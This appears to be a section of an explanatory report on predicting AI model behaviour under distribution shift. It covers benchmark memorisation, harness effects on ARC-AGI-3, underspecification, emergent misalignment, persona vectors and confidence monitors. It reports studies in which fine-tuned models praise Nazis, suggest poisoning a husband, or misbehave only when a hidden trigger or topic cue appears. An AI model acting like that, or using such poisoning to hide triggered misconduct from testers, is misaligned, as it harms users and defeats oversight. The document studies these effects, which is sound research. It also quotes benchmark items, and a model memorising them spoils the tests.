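| Original | A shop packs 6 candles in a box. It sells 4 boxes on Monday and twice as many on Tuesday. How many candles does it sell over the two days? | 72 |
| New problem of similar difficulty | A gardener plants 5 rows of 7 tulips and 9 more by the gate. Half of them are red. How many are red? | 22 |
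| Other names and numbers | A shop packs 7 soaps in a box. It sells 13 boxes on Monday and twice as many on Tuesday. How many soaps does it sell over the two days? | 273 |
| Irrelevant detail | The original, with the added sentence "Three of Tuesday's boxes have blue ribbons." | 72 |
| Different method | A shop packs 6 candles in a box. It sells 4 boxes on Monday, and twice as many over the two days as on Tuesday. How many candles does it sell over the two days? | 48 |

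In the last version, if the shop sells t boxes on Tuesday, then 4 + t = 2t, so t is 4 and the total is 8 boxes. A model that still doubles Monday's sales will answer 72 again. A model that has memorised only the number 72 will get the tulip and soap versions wrong but the ribbon version right. The meaning of a lower score therefore depends on which change the researchers made.

### New questions of similar difficulty

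Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested for memorisation with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems. They modelled it on GSM8K, a popular collection of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. People wrote the problems without using a language model. Zhang and colleagues dropped any problem on which a second person got a different answer, then removed more until the answers were similar in size to those in GSM8K.

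A lower score on the new problems suggests memorisation only if they are no harder than the old ones. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another group had 15 minutes for each set and solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones, so the new problems were, if anything, slightly easier.

The worst models lost about 8 percentage points. Each test has over 1,200 questions, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of 3 points for a model with 80% accuracy. Chance could therefore explain a loss of 2 points, but it is an unlikely explanation for a loss of 8. The pattern within model families is stronger evidence that some scores were inflated. Almost every size and version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models lost little or nothing.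 Models with inflated scores had also learned some arithmetic, since Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved over half the new problems.

To test whether memorisation was the cause, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test questions. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to lose more accuracy on the new questions, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the most inflated scores assigned the text a fairly low probability, and the Llemma models, whose public training data contain a few GSM8K problems, showed almost no inflation. Developers can also inflate a score without training on the test, by collecting similar problems or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best. Whatever the cause, the score on the old test overstates how well the model will do on new questions of the same kind.

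GSM1k was built to be as similar to GSM8K as possible, so it is a poor test of how models handle inputs that really are different. It is also of little use for testing the strongest models, which already scored over 95% on GSM8K by mid-2024.

### Other names and numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 problems, and tested 25 models. As with common and rare shift ciphers, the solution steps stay the same and only the familiarity changes. Another version, GSM-NoOp, adds irrelevant details to the problems.

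| Model | 100 original problems | Other names and numbers | With an irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing the numbers affected average scores more than changing only the names, which made little difference. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

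Other researchers questioned whether the drops from new names and numbers were real. The original scores come from only 100 questions, and a model that gets 87 of them right could plausibly have a true accuracy from 79% to 92%. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact in their significance test. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, argue that it is a sample too. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not significant if the score is treated as a sample, but reply that someone who understands a problem should solve every renamed copy of it, so any variation between copies is a bad sign. A forecaster cannot tell from this how far accuracy will fall, though it may be a fair test of understanding. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* adds that the usual error bars are much too narrow for tests this small.

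Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a method that allows each template its own level of difficulty. Only eight showed a statistically significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and allowing for this removed the significance in four of the eight. (With 100 templates, a real drop of a few points could go undetected, so the other 12 models may not be unaffected.)

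Harder arithmetic can explain only part of Gemma2-9b-it's 8-point drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that 98.9% of the model's equations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. If a problem needs four calculations and errors are independent, the chance of getting all four right falls by about 2 points, from 95.7% to 93.4%.

The causes also differed between models. Phi-2's drop disappeared when Długosz and colleagues had it write a short program for each problem. Gemma-2b's disappeared when the prompt had it list the known quantities first. For five of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant under any of four new prompt formats. A drop measured with one prompt is therefore a poor predictor of the drop with another. All 20 models are old and have fewer than 30 billion parameters. In the original study, the strongest models' scores barely changed, except for o1-preview's,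 which fell by about 3 points.

### Irrelevant details

The much larger drops on GSM-NoOp are too big to be explained by chance. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct answer is 190. Both o1-mini and a Llama model subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

The dispute is over whether such details are irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their GSM-NoOp problems, so Opus 4.6 wrote new details for 945 problems. On all 945, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged that the added details could not reasonably affect the answer in only 117 of the problems. On those 117, the three models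 lost between 0 and 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no loss.

GPT-4o was the same version as in 2024, so its recovery came from the choice of questions and not from progress in AI. This suggests that much of the original drop came from ambiguous questions. But the filter may have made the test too easy. It excluded a question with a remark that some items had been on sale at another price the month before, which a careful reader would ignore. If the same details confuse GPT-5.5 and the models under test, GPT-5.5 will remove the questions those models get wrong by labelling them ambiguous. A second AI auditor kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, and the drops were still close to zero. Human judgements of relevance would be more convincing.

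Some of the original errors were also plain mistakes. One problem gave current prices and included the fact that they had been 10% lower last year. When o1-preview was asked what the customer should pay now, it subtracted 10% from the current prices.

### Edits that require a different method

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) made two altered versions of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of American school competition problems. One version has a simple edit, which leaves the original solution method valid, and the other has a hard edit, which changes about as little of the text but makes that method fail. Twelve PhD students wrote the edits. The researchers tested 18 models without letting them run code, because a brute-force search can solve many of the problems.

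| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

Every model did worse after the hard edits, and for most the drop was well beyond sampling error. The simple edits had less effect, except on a few models that had apparently memorised solutions. MetaMath-13B solved 32% of the original problems that came from MATH's public training set but 5% of those from its test set. After simple edits, it solved 7% of the training-set problems and 8% of the test-set problems.

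One original problem is to find the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard edit, the three give presentations in order, and the problem is to find the probability that the second presenter sits next to both the first and the third. The second presenter must then sit in the middle, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced this to the original problem and answered 1/12.

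It is uncertain how often models misapply memorised methods. Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers from o1-mini and attributed 40% of them to a memorised method or goal. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 20% to 60%. Greater difficulty explains the rest of the drop in accuracy, since Huang and colleagues wrote the hard edits to require more advanced skills. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also notes that these edits make the problems more complex. Comparing how well people solve the original and edited problems, as Zhang and colleagues did for GSM1k, would help to separate difficulty from misapplied methods.

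In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues controlled for difficulty by comparing answers to the same edited problems with and without the original problem and its solution as an example. The example helped nearly all the models on problems with simple edits. On problems with hard edits, it corrected some answers and made others wrong, and the net gain was under 5 points for most models. Some of the new errors may be due to chance, but the result fits the idea that a familiar solution can mislead a model that would otherwise have succeeded.

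All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and today's leading models are far stronger. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very advanced problems, so it probably has the skill to solve edited school problems. But a high score on hard problems does not show whether it always notices that a familiar problem has changed.

### The test setup can shift too

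ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so a model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents it as a measure of how well AI systems adapt to unfamiliar environments. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people, so a score of 60% does not mean that the model finished 60% of the games. A test result also depends on the software that runs the test.

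The software, often called a harness, shows the model each new screen and determines how much of its earlier play the model can still use. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI reran the public games with the reasoning kept and the older material summarised, as in its own products, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

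The gap was still large for the next model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares a standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes, with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning made little difference to the model's score with the adapted harness. With the standard harness, the model scored lower with a little reasoning than with none. Even without reasoning, it scored 34 points higher with the adapted harness than at maximum reasoning effort with the standard one.

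Comparisons between models can mislead if they ignore the harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the first score came from the adapted harness and the second from the standard one. With the standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

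The right harness depends on whose use is being forecast. The settings OpenAI recommends are the ones it uses in its own products, so they are the better guide for people who use those products. A company whose own software discards the model's reasoning should expect a result closer to the standard one. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepts general-purpose settings that are open to all customers, as long as testers state the settings and the cost. He acknowledges that using different settings for different companies may make comparisons less fair.

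### Whether robustness carries over

A few shift tests can't necessarily replace many, because a model that withstands one change may not withstand another. GPT-4o's score barely fell when the names and numbers changed, but it fell 32 points when Mirzadeh and colleagues added a detail to each problem, though some of those details were ambiguous.

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) tracked models' scores on several out-of-distribution test sets during fine-tuning. Two scores may rise together simply because the model is getting better at the task, so the study removed the part of each score that in-distribution performance could predict and correlated what was left. It found no simple rule for when success on one out-of-distribution test set carries over to another.

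*Evaluating Multi-Dimensional Generalization of Large Language Models in Temporal Extraction Tasks* (2026) is somewhat more hopeful. It ranked models by how well they found expressions of time in different kinds of text, and most of the rankings agreed moderately or strongly. But some pairs of rankings were negatively correlated, so models that did well on one kind of text tended to do worse on the other. Rankings can also agree just because some models are better overall, so the agreement is weaker evidence that robustness itself carries over. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) found that even copies of one model can differ widely on an unfamiliar test, in this case HANS, which tests sentence structure.

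### Training against the test

Once a shift test is well known, developers can train on similar material, but any resulting improvement may not extend to the next change in the test. Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Phi-3.5, on 10,000 problems with one extra condition, such as a further price reduction in a question about phone charges. The model became slightly better at new problems of this type but worse at problems with two extra conditions.

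Repeated testing can have a similar effect without any access to the questions, because developers keep whatever raises the score. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that competitors ran about 10,000 evaluations on an earlier ARC benchmark over four years, and that its creators suspect overfitting. ARC-AGI-3's designers chose interactive games partly because developers had begun to tailor their training data to the older puzzles. In March 2026, the designers believed it was the only general test of its kind that AI had not mastered. About six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it.

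Keeping a test secret slows this down but makes its questions harder to check. Zhang and colleagues withheld GSM1k at first and promised to publish it by June 2025. GSM-NoOp remained unpublished, so other researchers could not determine how many of its details were ambiguous.

Keeping a test secret also doesn't make it cover changes that its designer never considered. The shop could test its model on reworded emails, emails with irrelevant details and emails that look like ordinary refund requests but need a different answer. If customers then start sending photographs of damaged goods, those results won't show how often the model misjudges the damage.

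## Training experiments in which equal test scores hide different behaviour

Researchers who train a model themselves know exactly what they added and can repeat the training with one thing changed, while people who test a finished model seldom know which inputs are new to it. Several of these training experiments have produced models that score about the same on a standard test but behave very differently elsewhere.

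### One hundred copies of one model

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. The copies started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same examples, differing only in the order of the examples and the random starting values of the last layer. On new MNLI pairs, the copies all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two gave the same answer 93% of the time on average.

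The copies were then tested on HANS. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced this test to expose shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. Random guessing scores 50% on HANS.

| Test pairs | Example | Lowest copy | Average | Highest copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | "Finally she turned back to him" implies "She turned to him" | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
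| HANS, shortcut misleads (all types) | | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Subject and object swapped | "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor" | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Passive sentences | "The student was stopped by the doctor" does not imply "The student stopped the doctor" | 0% | 1% | 4% |

From one copy's results, a researcher could have predicted that the other 99 would also fail on passive sentences, but could have learned little about how they would handle swapped subjects and objects.

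Later work suggests that the copies had learned distinct solutions. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the copies that did well on the word-overlap pairs and those that failed lie in separate basins of the loss. A basin is a region of possible weights where the loss is low, and going from one basin to another means passing through worse models. In principle, a developer could use this to sort copies into two groups without any HANS labels, but would still need some labels to find out which group was better. (Other researchers have trained 270 small models on a parentheses task to see whether a model's internals reveal which rule it has learned.)

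### When the data do not settle the solution

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on new data from the training source. The procedure has no criterion for choosing among these models, so arbitrary details such as the order of the training examples determine which one it returns.

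When a shortcut improves the standard score, as with the photos of indoor cats, training favours it, so repeated runs should share the fault. Underspecification instead makes the runs differ, so D'Amour and colleagues looked for variation between runs as well as a drop in accuracy.

In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary photos, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated photos, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. On brightened photos the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so the copies were much more alike under some changes than others. A copy's score on ordinary photos did not reliably predict its score on the altered ones.

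This is compatible with the straight lines that Miller and colleagues found across models whose ID accuracy varied widely. For copies with almost the same ID accuracy, a line predicts almost the same OOD accuracy, and D'Amour and colleagues measured the remaining scatter.

They found similar variation in models meant for real use. Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease differed more on images from a new type of camera than on the standard test. Two copies with nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types had clearly different calibration on the new one. In a language experiment, models that had to work out whom a pronoun referred to scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, yet relied to different degrees on stereotypes about which professions are male or female. A developer who retrains a model with the same recipe therefore needs to repeat the tests on unfamiliar inputs,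 even if the standard score has not changed.

### Narrow training and broad misconduct

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a more dramatic case, in a study that *Nature* later published. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for computer code, each followed by a reply that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. They then asked the models questions unrelated to code. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) recounts that some answers praised Nazis or recommended enslaving humans, and one suggested that a user poison her husband. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment, where misalignment means malicious, deceptive or dangerous behaviour that the developers did not intend.

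The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a set of eight questions and 5.9% of the time on a set of 48. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) explain in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rates differ because Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions after seeing interesting behaviour but registered the 48 beforehand. The lower figure is therefore the better guide to how often the effect appears.

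The control experiments helped to narrow down the cause. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes most of them.

| Fine-tuning data | Behaviour on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Flawed code without a warning | Misaligned answers in a minority of cases |
| The same requests with secure code | No misalignment found |
| The same flawed code, but users ask for it for educational purposes | No misalignment found |
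| Flawed code only when a trigger appears in the request | Misaligned when the trigger is present, normal otherwise |
| Examples that teach the model to accept harmful requests | Accepts more harmful requests, but gives far fewer malicious answers to innocent questions |

The flawed replies were identical in the first and third rows, so the code alone did not determine the outcome. The assistant's intentions, as implied by the training data, also seemed to matter.

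Before they published, Betley and colleagues asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results would be. The respondents rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the admiration for Hitler and the hostility to humans. This is good evidence that specialists did not generally expect the effect, but weaker evidence about their ability to forecast, because someone who gave a result a 10% chance could still find it surprising.

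### How regular the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it much less consistent in other models. They trained each of 12 open models on flawed code and on secure code, with two random seeds, and tested for a significant difference between the two versions. Only two models, both with over 200 billion parameters, showed a significant difference with both seeds. Three others showed it with a single seed, so the random seed could affect the result here too. In five of the seven affected runs, the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task before the misalignment became significant, so a forecast based only on the training data would miss the effect of when training stops.

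The rate of misaligned answers also varies widely with the kind of training data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of unrelated prompts after training on medical, financial or sports material. *Position* (2026), a critique of this field, reports rates of 5.9% and 4.5% after training on harmless data about aesthetic and scatological preferences, which are close to the rates in some experiments with malicious data. A raw rate therefore can't show that a flaw in the data caused the misaligned answers without a comparison like the one with secure code.

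How often a model misbehaves before fine-tuning is also a poor guide to how it will behave afterwards. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models that had misbehaved much less often beforehand still became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that fine-tuned models that misbehave at the same rate on the eight original questions can do so in different ways.

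### Misconduct that standard questions miss

Developers may try to prevent emergent misalignment by mixing flawed examples with harmless ones. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested this with mixtures of flawed code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was flawed code. When the same questions included an instruction to format the answer as Python code, the rate rose to 22.3% for a mixture with 20% flawed code and 25.0% for one with 90%.

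The cue that triggers misaligned answers can be a topic instead of a format. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The trained model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, was no lower than before the training.

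After further training on up to 10,000 harmless conversations, models looked aligned on the standard questions, but cues related to code still brought out misconduct. Dubiński and colleagues also revised one of the original control results, finding that GPT-4.1 trained on flawed code "for educational purposes" did become misaligned when the test questions resembled its training prompts.

HANS exposes differences between copies of BERT because its designers knew which shortcut to test. A tester who does not know that a model's training included poisoned fish recipes has no particular reason to ask about fishing trips.

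### Whether the spread can be anticipated

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) replied in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* that a trait spreads from one subject to another regularly enough to forecast. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, or on sycophantic (excessively flattering) replies to legal or medical questions. They varied the amount of data, the length of training and other settings, and had another language model judge how often each trait appeared. After the probit transform, a trait's rate in a new subject was close to a linear function of its rate in the training subject, as Miller and colleagues had found for accuracy.

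Suppose the line has a slope of 0.6 and an intercept of −0.8. If half of a model's medical answers are unsafe, the forecast for household repairs is Φ(−0.8), or about 21%. If 90% of its medical answers are unsafe, the forecast is about 49%.

A stricter test is to fit the line to four models and use it to predict the fifth. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice, and some models departed from the common line. When models were trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, one had a slope of 0.16, while the others ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. The slope also depends on which part of the network developers train. Updating only the last three layers usually made the line shallower for unsafe advice, so less of the behaviour spread.

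Using such a line requires earlier models' results in both subjects and the new model's rate in the first subject, which can be measured only after training. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to make predictions before training. Their benchmark has over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase a given kind of misbehaviour, such as deception. The test cases involve models and datasets that the forecaster has not learned from.

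Leading language models reached AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.65 when asked directly for a forecast, while Chen and colleagues' system reached 0.801. In that system, a language model inspects the dataset and rates how strongly and how broadly the examples push toward a given misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combines these ratings with how often that misbehaviour usually emerges and how often the target model already shows it.

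They measured the quality of the probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the misbehaviour increased, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. The misbehaviour increased in about 22% of test cases, so giving every case a 22% chance would score about 0.17. Their system scored 0.134. When they gave its four inputs to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model ranked the cases almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.785, but its Brier score was 0.206, worse than that of the constant forecast.

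These outcomes come from multiple-choice questions, and success on them may not carry over to conversation. Chen and colleagues used the system to find and remove suspicious examples from a real collection of chats. Models trained on the remaining examples usually did better on the multiple-choice test but showed no clear benefit in long, open-ended conversations.

The system also had hundreds of earlier outcomes to learn from, whereas the researchers in Betley and colleagues' survey were judging an effect that nobody had named yet. The system's success shows that forecasters can learn to predict more cases of a known kind of failure, but not that they would have predicted the first one.

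### Persona vectors as a forecast

Reading the training data may not be enough if the warning signs are not visible in the text. *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues (a different team), uses the model's activations instead. The researchers prompt a model to show a trait, such as malice, and then to suppress it. Subtracting the average activations in the second case from those in the first gives a direction v, the persona vector. The projection of a training example with activations h is

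score = (h · v) / ‖v‖

where h · v multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. If v is (3, 4), its length is 5. An example with activations (2, 1) scores (6 + 4)/5 = 2, and one with activations (1, 3) scores (3 + 12)/5 = 3. The second example points further in the direction of the trait. (Real vectors have thousands of entries.)

The idea behind the forecast is that fine-tuning often strengthens a pattern the model already has. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that if fine-tuning adds a constant amount of v to the activations, it has the same effect as steering, which adds v by hand while the model runs. Other experiments support this idea. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers found a "toxic persona" feature that responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature pushed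 a model toward misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues steered single features in four open models that had been well behaved and produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues found that persona vectors could predict changes in a model's character and identify the training data that would cause them. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports higher accuracy from combining such vectors with an estimate of how each training example would change the model's weights.

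Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tested a related method that does not need a separate direction for each trait. They average a model's activations over the whole training set, add that average to the activations while the model answers test questions, and use its answers as the forecast. The training data looked unrelated to the preferences it was meant to instil, and neither keyword searches nor GPT-4o detected the bias. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target as its favourite.

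| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The forecast for Reagan had the right direction but was far too low, and the one for New York was completely wrong. Wang and colleagues also tried several strengths for the added signal and reported the best result, which someone making a real forecast could not do. The method took roughly a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning, so it may be useful as a quick warning, but it does not reliably predict the size of the effect. Outsiders also cannot use it on commercial models whose activations they cannot access.

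### From altered models to deployed ones

BERT is tiny by current standards, and a leading model of 2026 would probably get the doctor and the lawyer right. The argument about underspecification still applies to larger models, because they can also fit the same data in different ways, but the amount of variation has to be measured for each model. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their image experiment with a stronger classifier trained on a much larger collection of photos. Its copies varied less than the first classifier's on pixelated photos (0.8 points against 2.4) but more on photos with altered contrast (1.9 against 0.8). Training a leading language model dozens of times to measure this would be extremely expensive. Users of one fixed copy need to know only how that copy behaves, so the variation matters most when a developer replaces it.

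The emergent misalignment experiments used small datasets full of one kind of flaw, and commercial developers would rarely train a model that way on purpose. In ordinary training, flawed examples are more likely to be scattered among harmless ones. Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that this mixing makes a model less likely to misbehave openly on standard questions and more likely to misbehave when particular cues are present. They cite two studies of more realistic settings, in which MacDiarmid and colleagues found context-dependent misalignment in a model after further safety training, and Murray and colleagues traced unintended behaviour in leading models to differences in format and style within their training data.

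How well a method works on a deliberately altered model may also depend on how researchers altered it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compared several ways of training the same unusual behaviour into a model and looked for signs of it in the activations. The signs were easier to find after some kinds of training than after others, and the ranking of the training methods changed when the researchers generated the training data differently. Commercial models acquire their faults by accident, over several stages of training, so a persona vector that gives good warnings about altered models still needs testing on commercial models.

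## Confidence scores, monitors and probes that flag likely failures

Once a model is in use, a warning system can estimate the risk of failure for each input. Some systems use the probabilities the model gives to its own words. Others use a second model that reads the conversation, or a probe on the first model's activations. Developers tune all of these on past examples, so the warning can fail on the same unfamiliar inputs as the model.

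### Confidence on familiar and unfamiliar inputs

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the label it chooses. For a language model answering a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter serves the same purpose. Longer answers need a different measure. A system can average the model's uncertainty over all the tokens, but this includes uncertainty about wording, which may be high even when uncertainty about the facts is low. It can also sample several answers and count how many agree, which takes more compute, or prompt the model to state its confidence, although such statements are often poorly calibrated.

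Developers commonly correct overconfidence with temperature scaling. A classifier computes a raw score for each label before it produces probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same constant, which developers choose to make confidence match accuracy on labelled data from the old setting. If two labels have raw scores of 3 and 1, the classifier is 88% confident in the first. Dividing by 2 gives 1.5 and 0.5, which lowers the confidence to 73% without changing which label the classifier chooses.

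Temperature scaling only partly corrects confidence scores on new data. Garg and colleagues measured the gap between classifiers' average confidence on new inputs and their true accuracy. Temperature scaling reduced this gap from 33.5 percentage points to 12.8 on satellite images, from 16.8 to 11.0 for a small language model that detected toxic comments, and from 8.0 to 2.4 for one that rated Amazon reviews.

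### Counting answers below a threshold

Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence, which predicts a model's error rate on new inputs and does not need its confidence to be calibrated. The method uses labelled data from the old setting to find a threshold such that the share of inputs with lower confidence equals the error rate. If a model gets 10% of familiar inputs wrong, the threshold is the confidence level that 10% of familiar inputs fall below. If 25% of new inputs fall below the same threshold, the method predicts an error rate of 25%.

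The table shows by how many percentage points the accuracy estimates differed from the true accuracy after temperature scaling. In the last two rows, classifiers sorted photos of living things into broad classes. The photos showed either the same kinds of living things as in training or different kinds from the same classes.

| New data | Error of average confidence | Error of thresholded confidence |
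|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Toxic comments | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Living things, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new kinds | 26.1 | 11.4 |

Thresholded confidence did better in every row, but an error of 11 points is large enough to make a poor model look acceptable. Labelled examples of other shifts did not solve the problem. Garg and colleagues took a rival method based on changes in average confidence and adjusted it using labelled photos of the familiar kinds under various distortions. On new kinds, the adjustment cut its error from 24.4 points to 13.3, still worse than the 10.2 points for thresholded confidence without any adjustment. (These figures come from a separate comparison, so they differ slightly from the table.)

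Some correct answers fall below the threshold and some errors fall above it, and the method works because these two groups are the same size in the old data. Suppose the shop checks its method on 1,000 familiar emails and then on two new batches. One batch contains unfamiliar jargon, and the other contains both the jargon and requests that fall under a new refund rule.

| | Familiar emails | New jargon | New jargon and refund rule |
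|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold, wrong | 60 | 150 | 150 |
| Below the threshold, right | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| Above the threshold, wrong | 40 | 100 | 300 |
| Above the threshold, right | 860 | 650 | 450 |
| Predicted accuracy | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| True accuracy | 90% | 75% | 55% |

In the last batch, 200 more answers are wrong, but the model's confidence in them is as high as before, so the forecast doesn't change. Some failure of this kind is unavoidable, given the proof that no method can estimate accuracy without assumptions about the shift.

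Garg and colleagues also analysed a toy classifier that relies on both a core feature and a spurious one. The method estimates the classifier's accuracy correctly if only the spurious feature's reliability changes. If the core feature also takes a narrower range of values, the method can overestimate accuracy, because some of the low-confidence correct answers that had offset the high-confidence errors no longer occur.

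### Doubt within a reasoned answer

A model that reasons step by step writes hundreds of tokens before its final answer, so a monitor can track the model's uncertainty as it reasons. *How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) measured how evenly the model spread probability over possible next tokens, the probability gap between the two most likely tokens, and three similar quantities. The study then trained a simple classifier on these measurements, taken from either the opening of the text or all of it, to predict whether the final answer would be wrong.

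They distinguish two ways of failing. In a committed failure, the model settles on a wrong approach early, and the opening predicts the error better than the full text. In persistent uncertainty, doubt builds up throughout, and the full text predicts best. They measure prediction with PR-AUC, which averages the share of flagged answers that are wrong as the classifier flags more answers. Random guessing scores about the same as the failure rate. When Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, solved programming problems, the classifier scored 0.43 using the first 256 tokens and 0.37 using the full text.

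The expected pattern held in 20 of 23 combinations of models and questions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Thoria and colleagues used the scores themselves to sort the combinations into the two types, so the 14 "committed" ones were guaranteed to show an early advantage. The average advantage was only 0.013. The researchers also excluded cases in which the model failed too rarely or too often for a reliable estimate.

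Their held-out tests also use questions from the same set as the training questions. They divided each set into five parts, trained the classifier on four, tested it on the fifth and repeated this for each part. A classifier trained on arithmetic was therefore never tested on answers about programming. The results show that a model's uncertainty contains information about its errors, but not that a warning system tuned on one subject would work on another.

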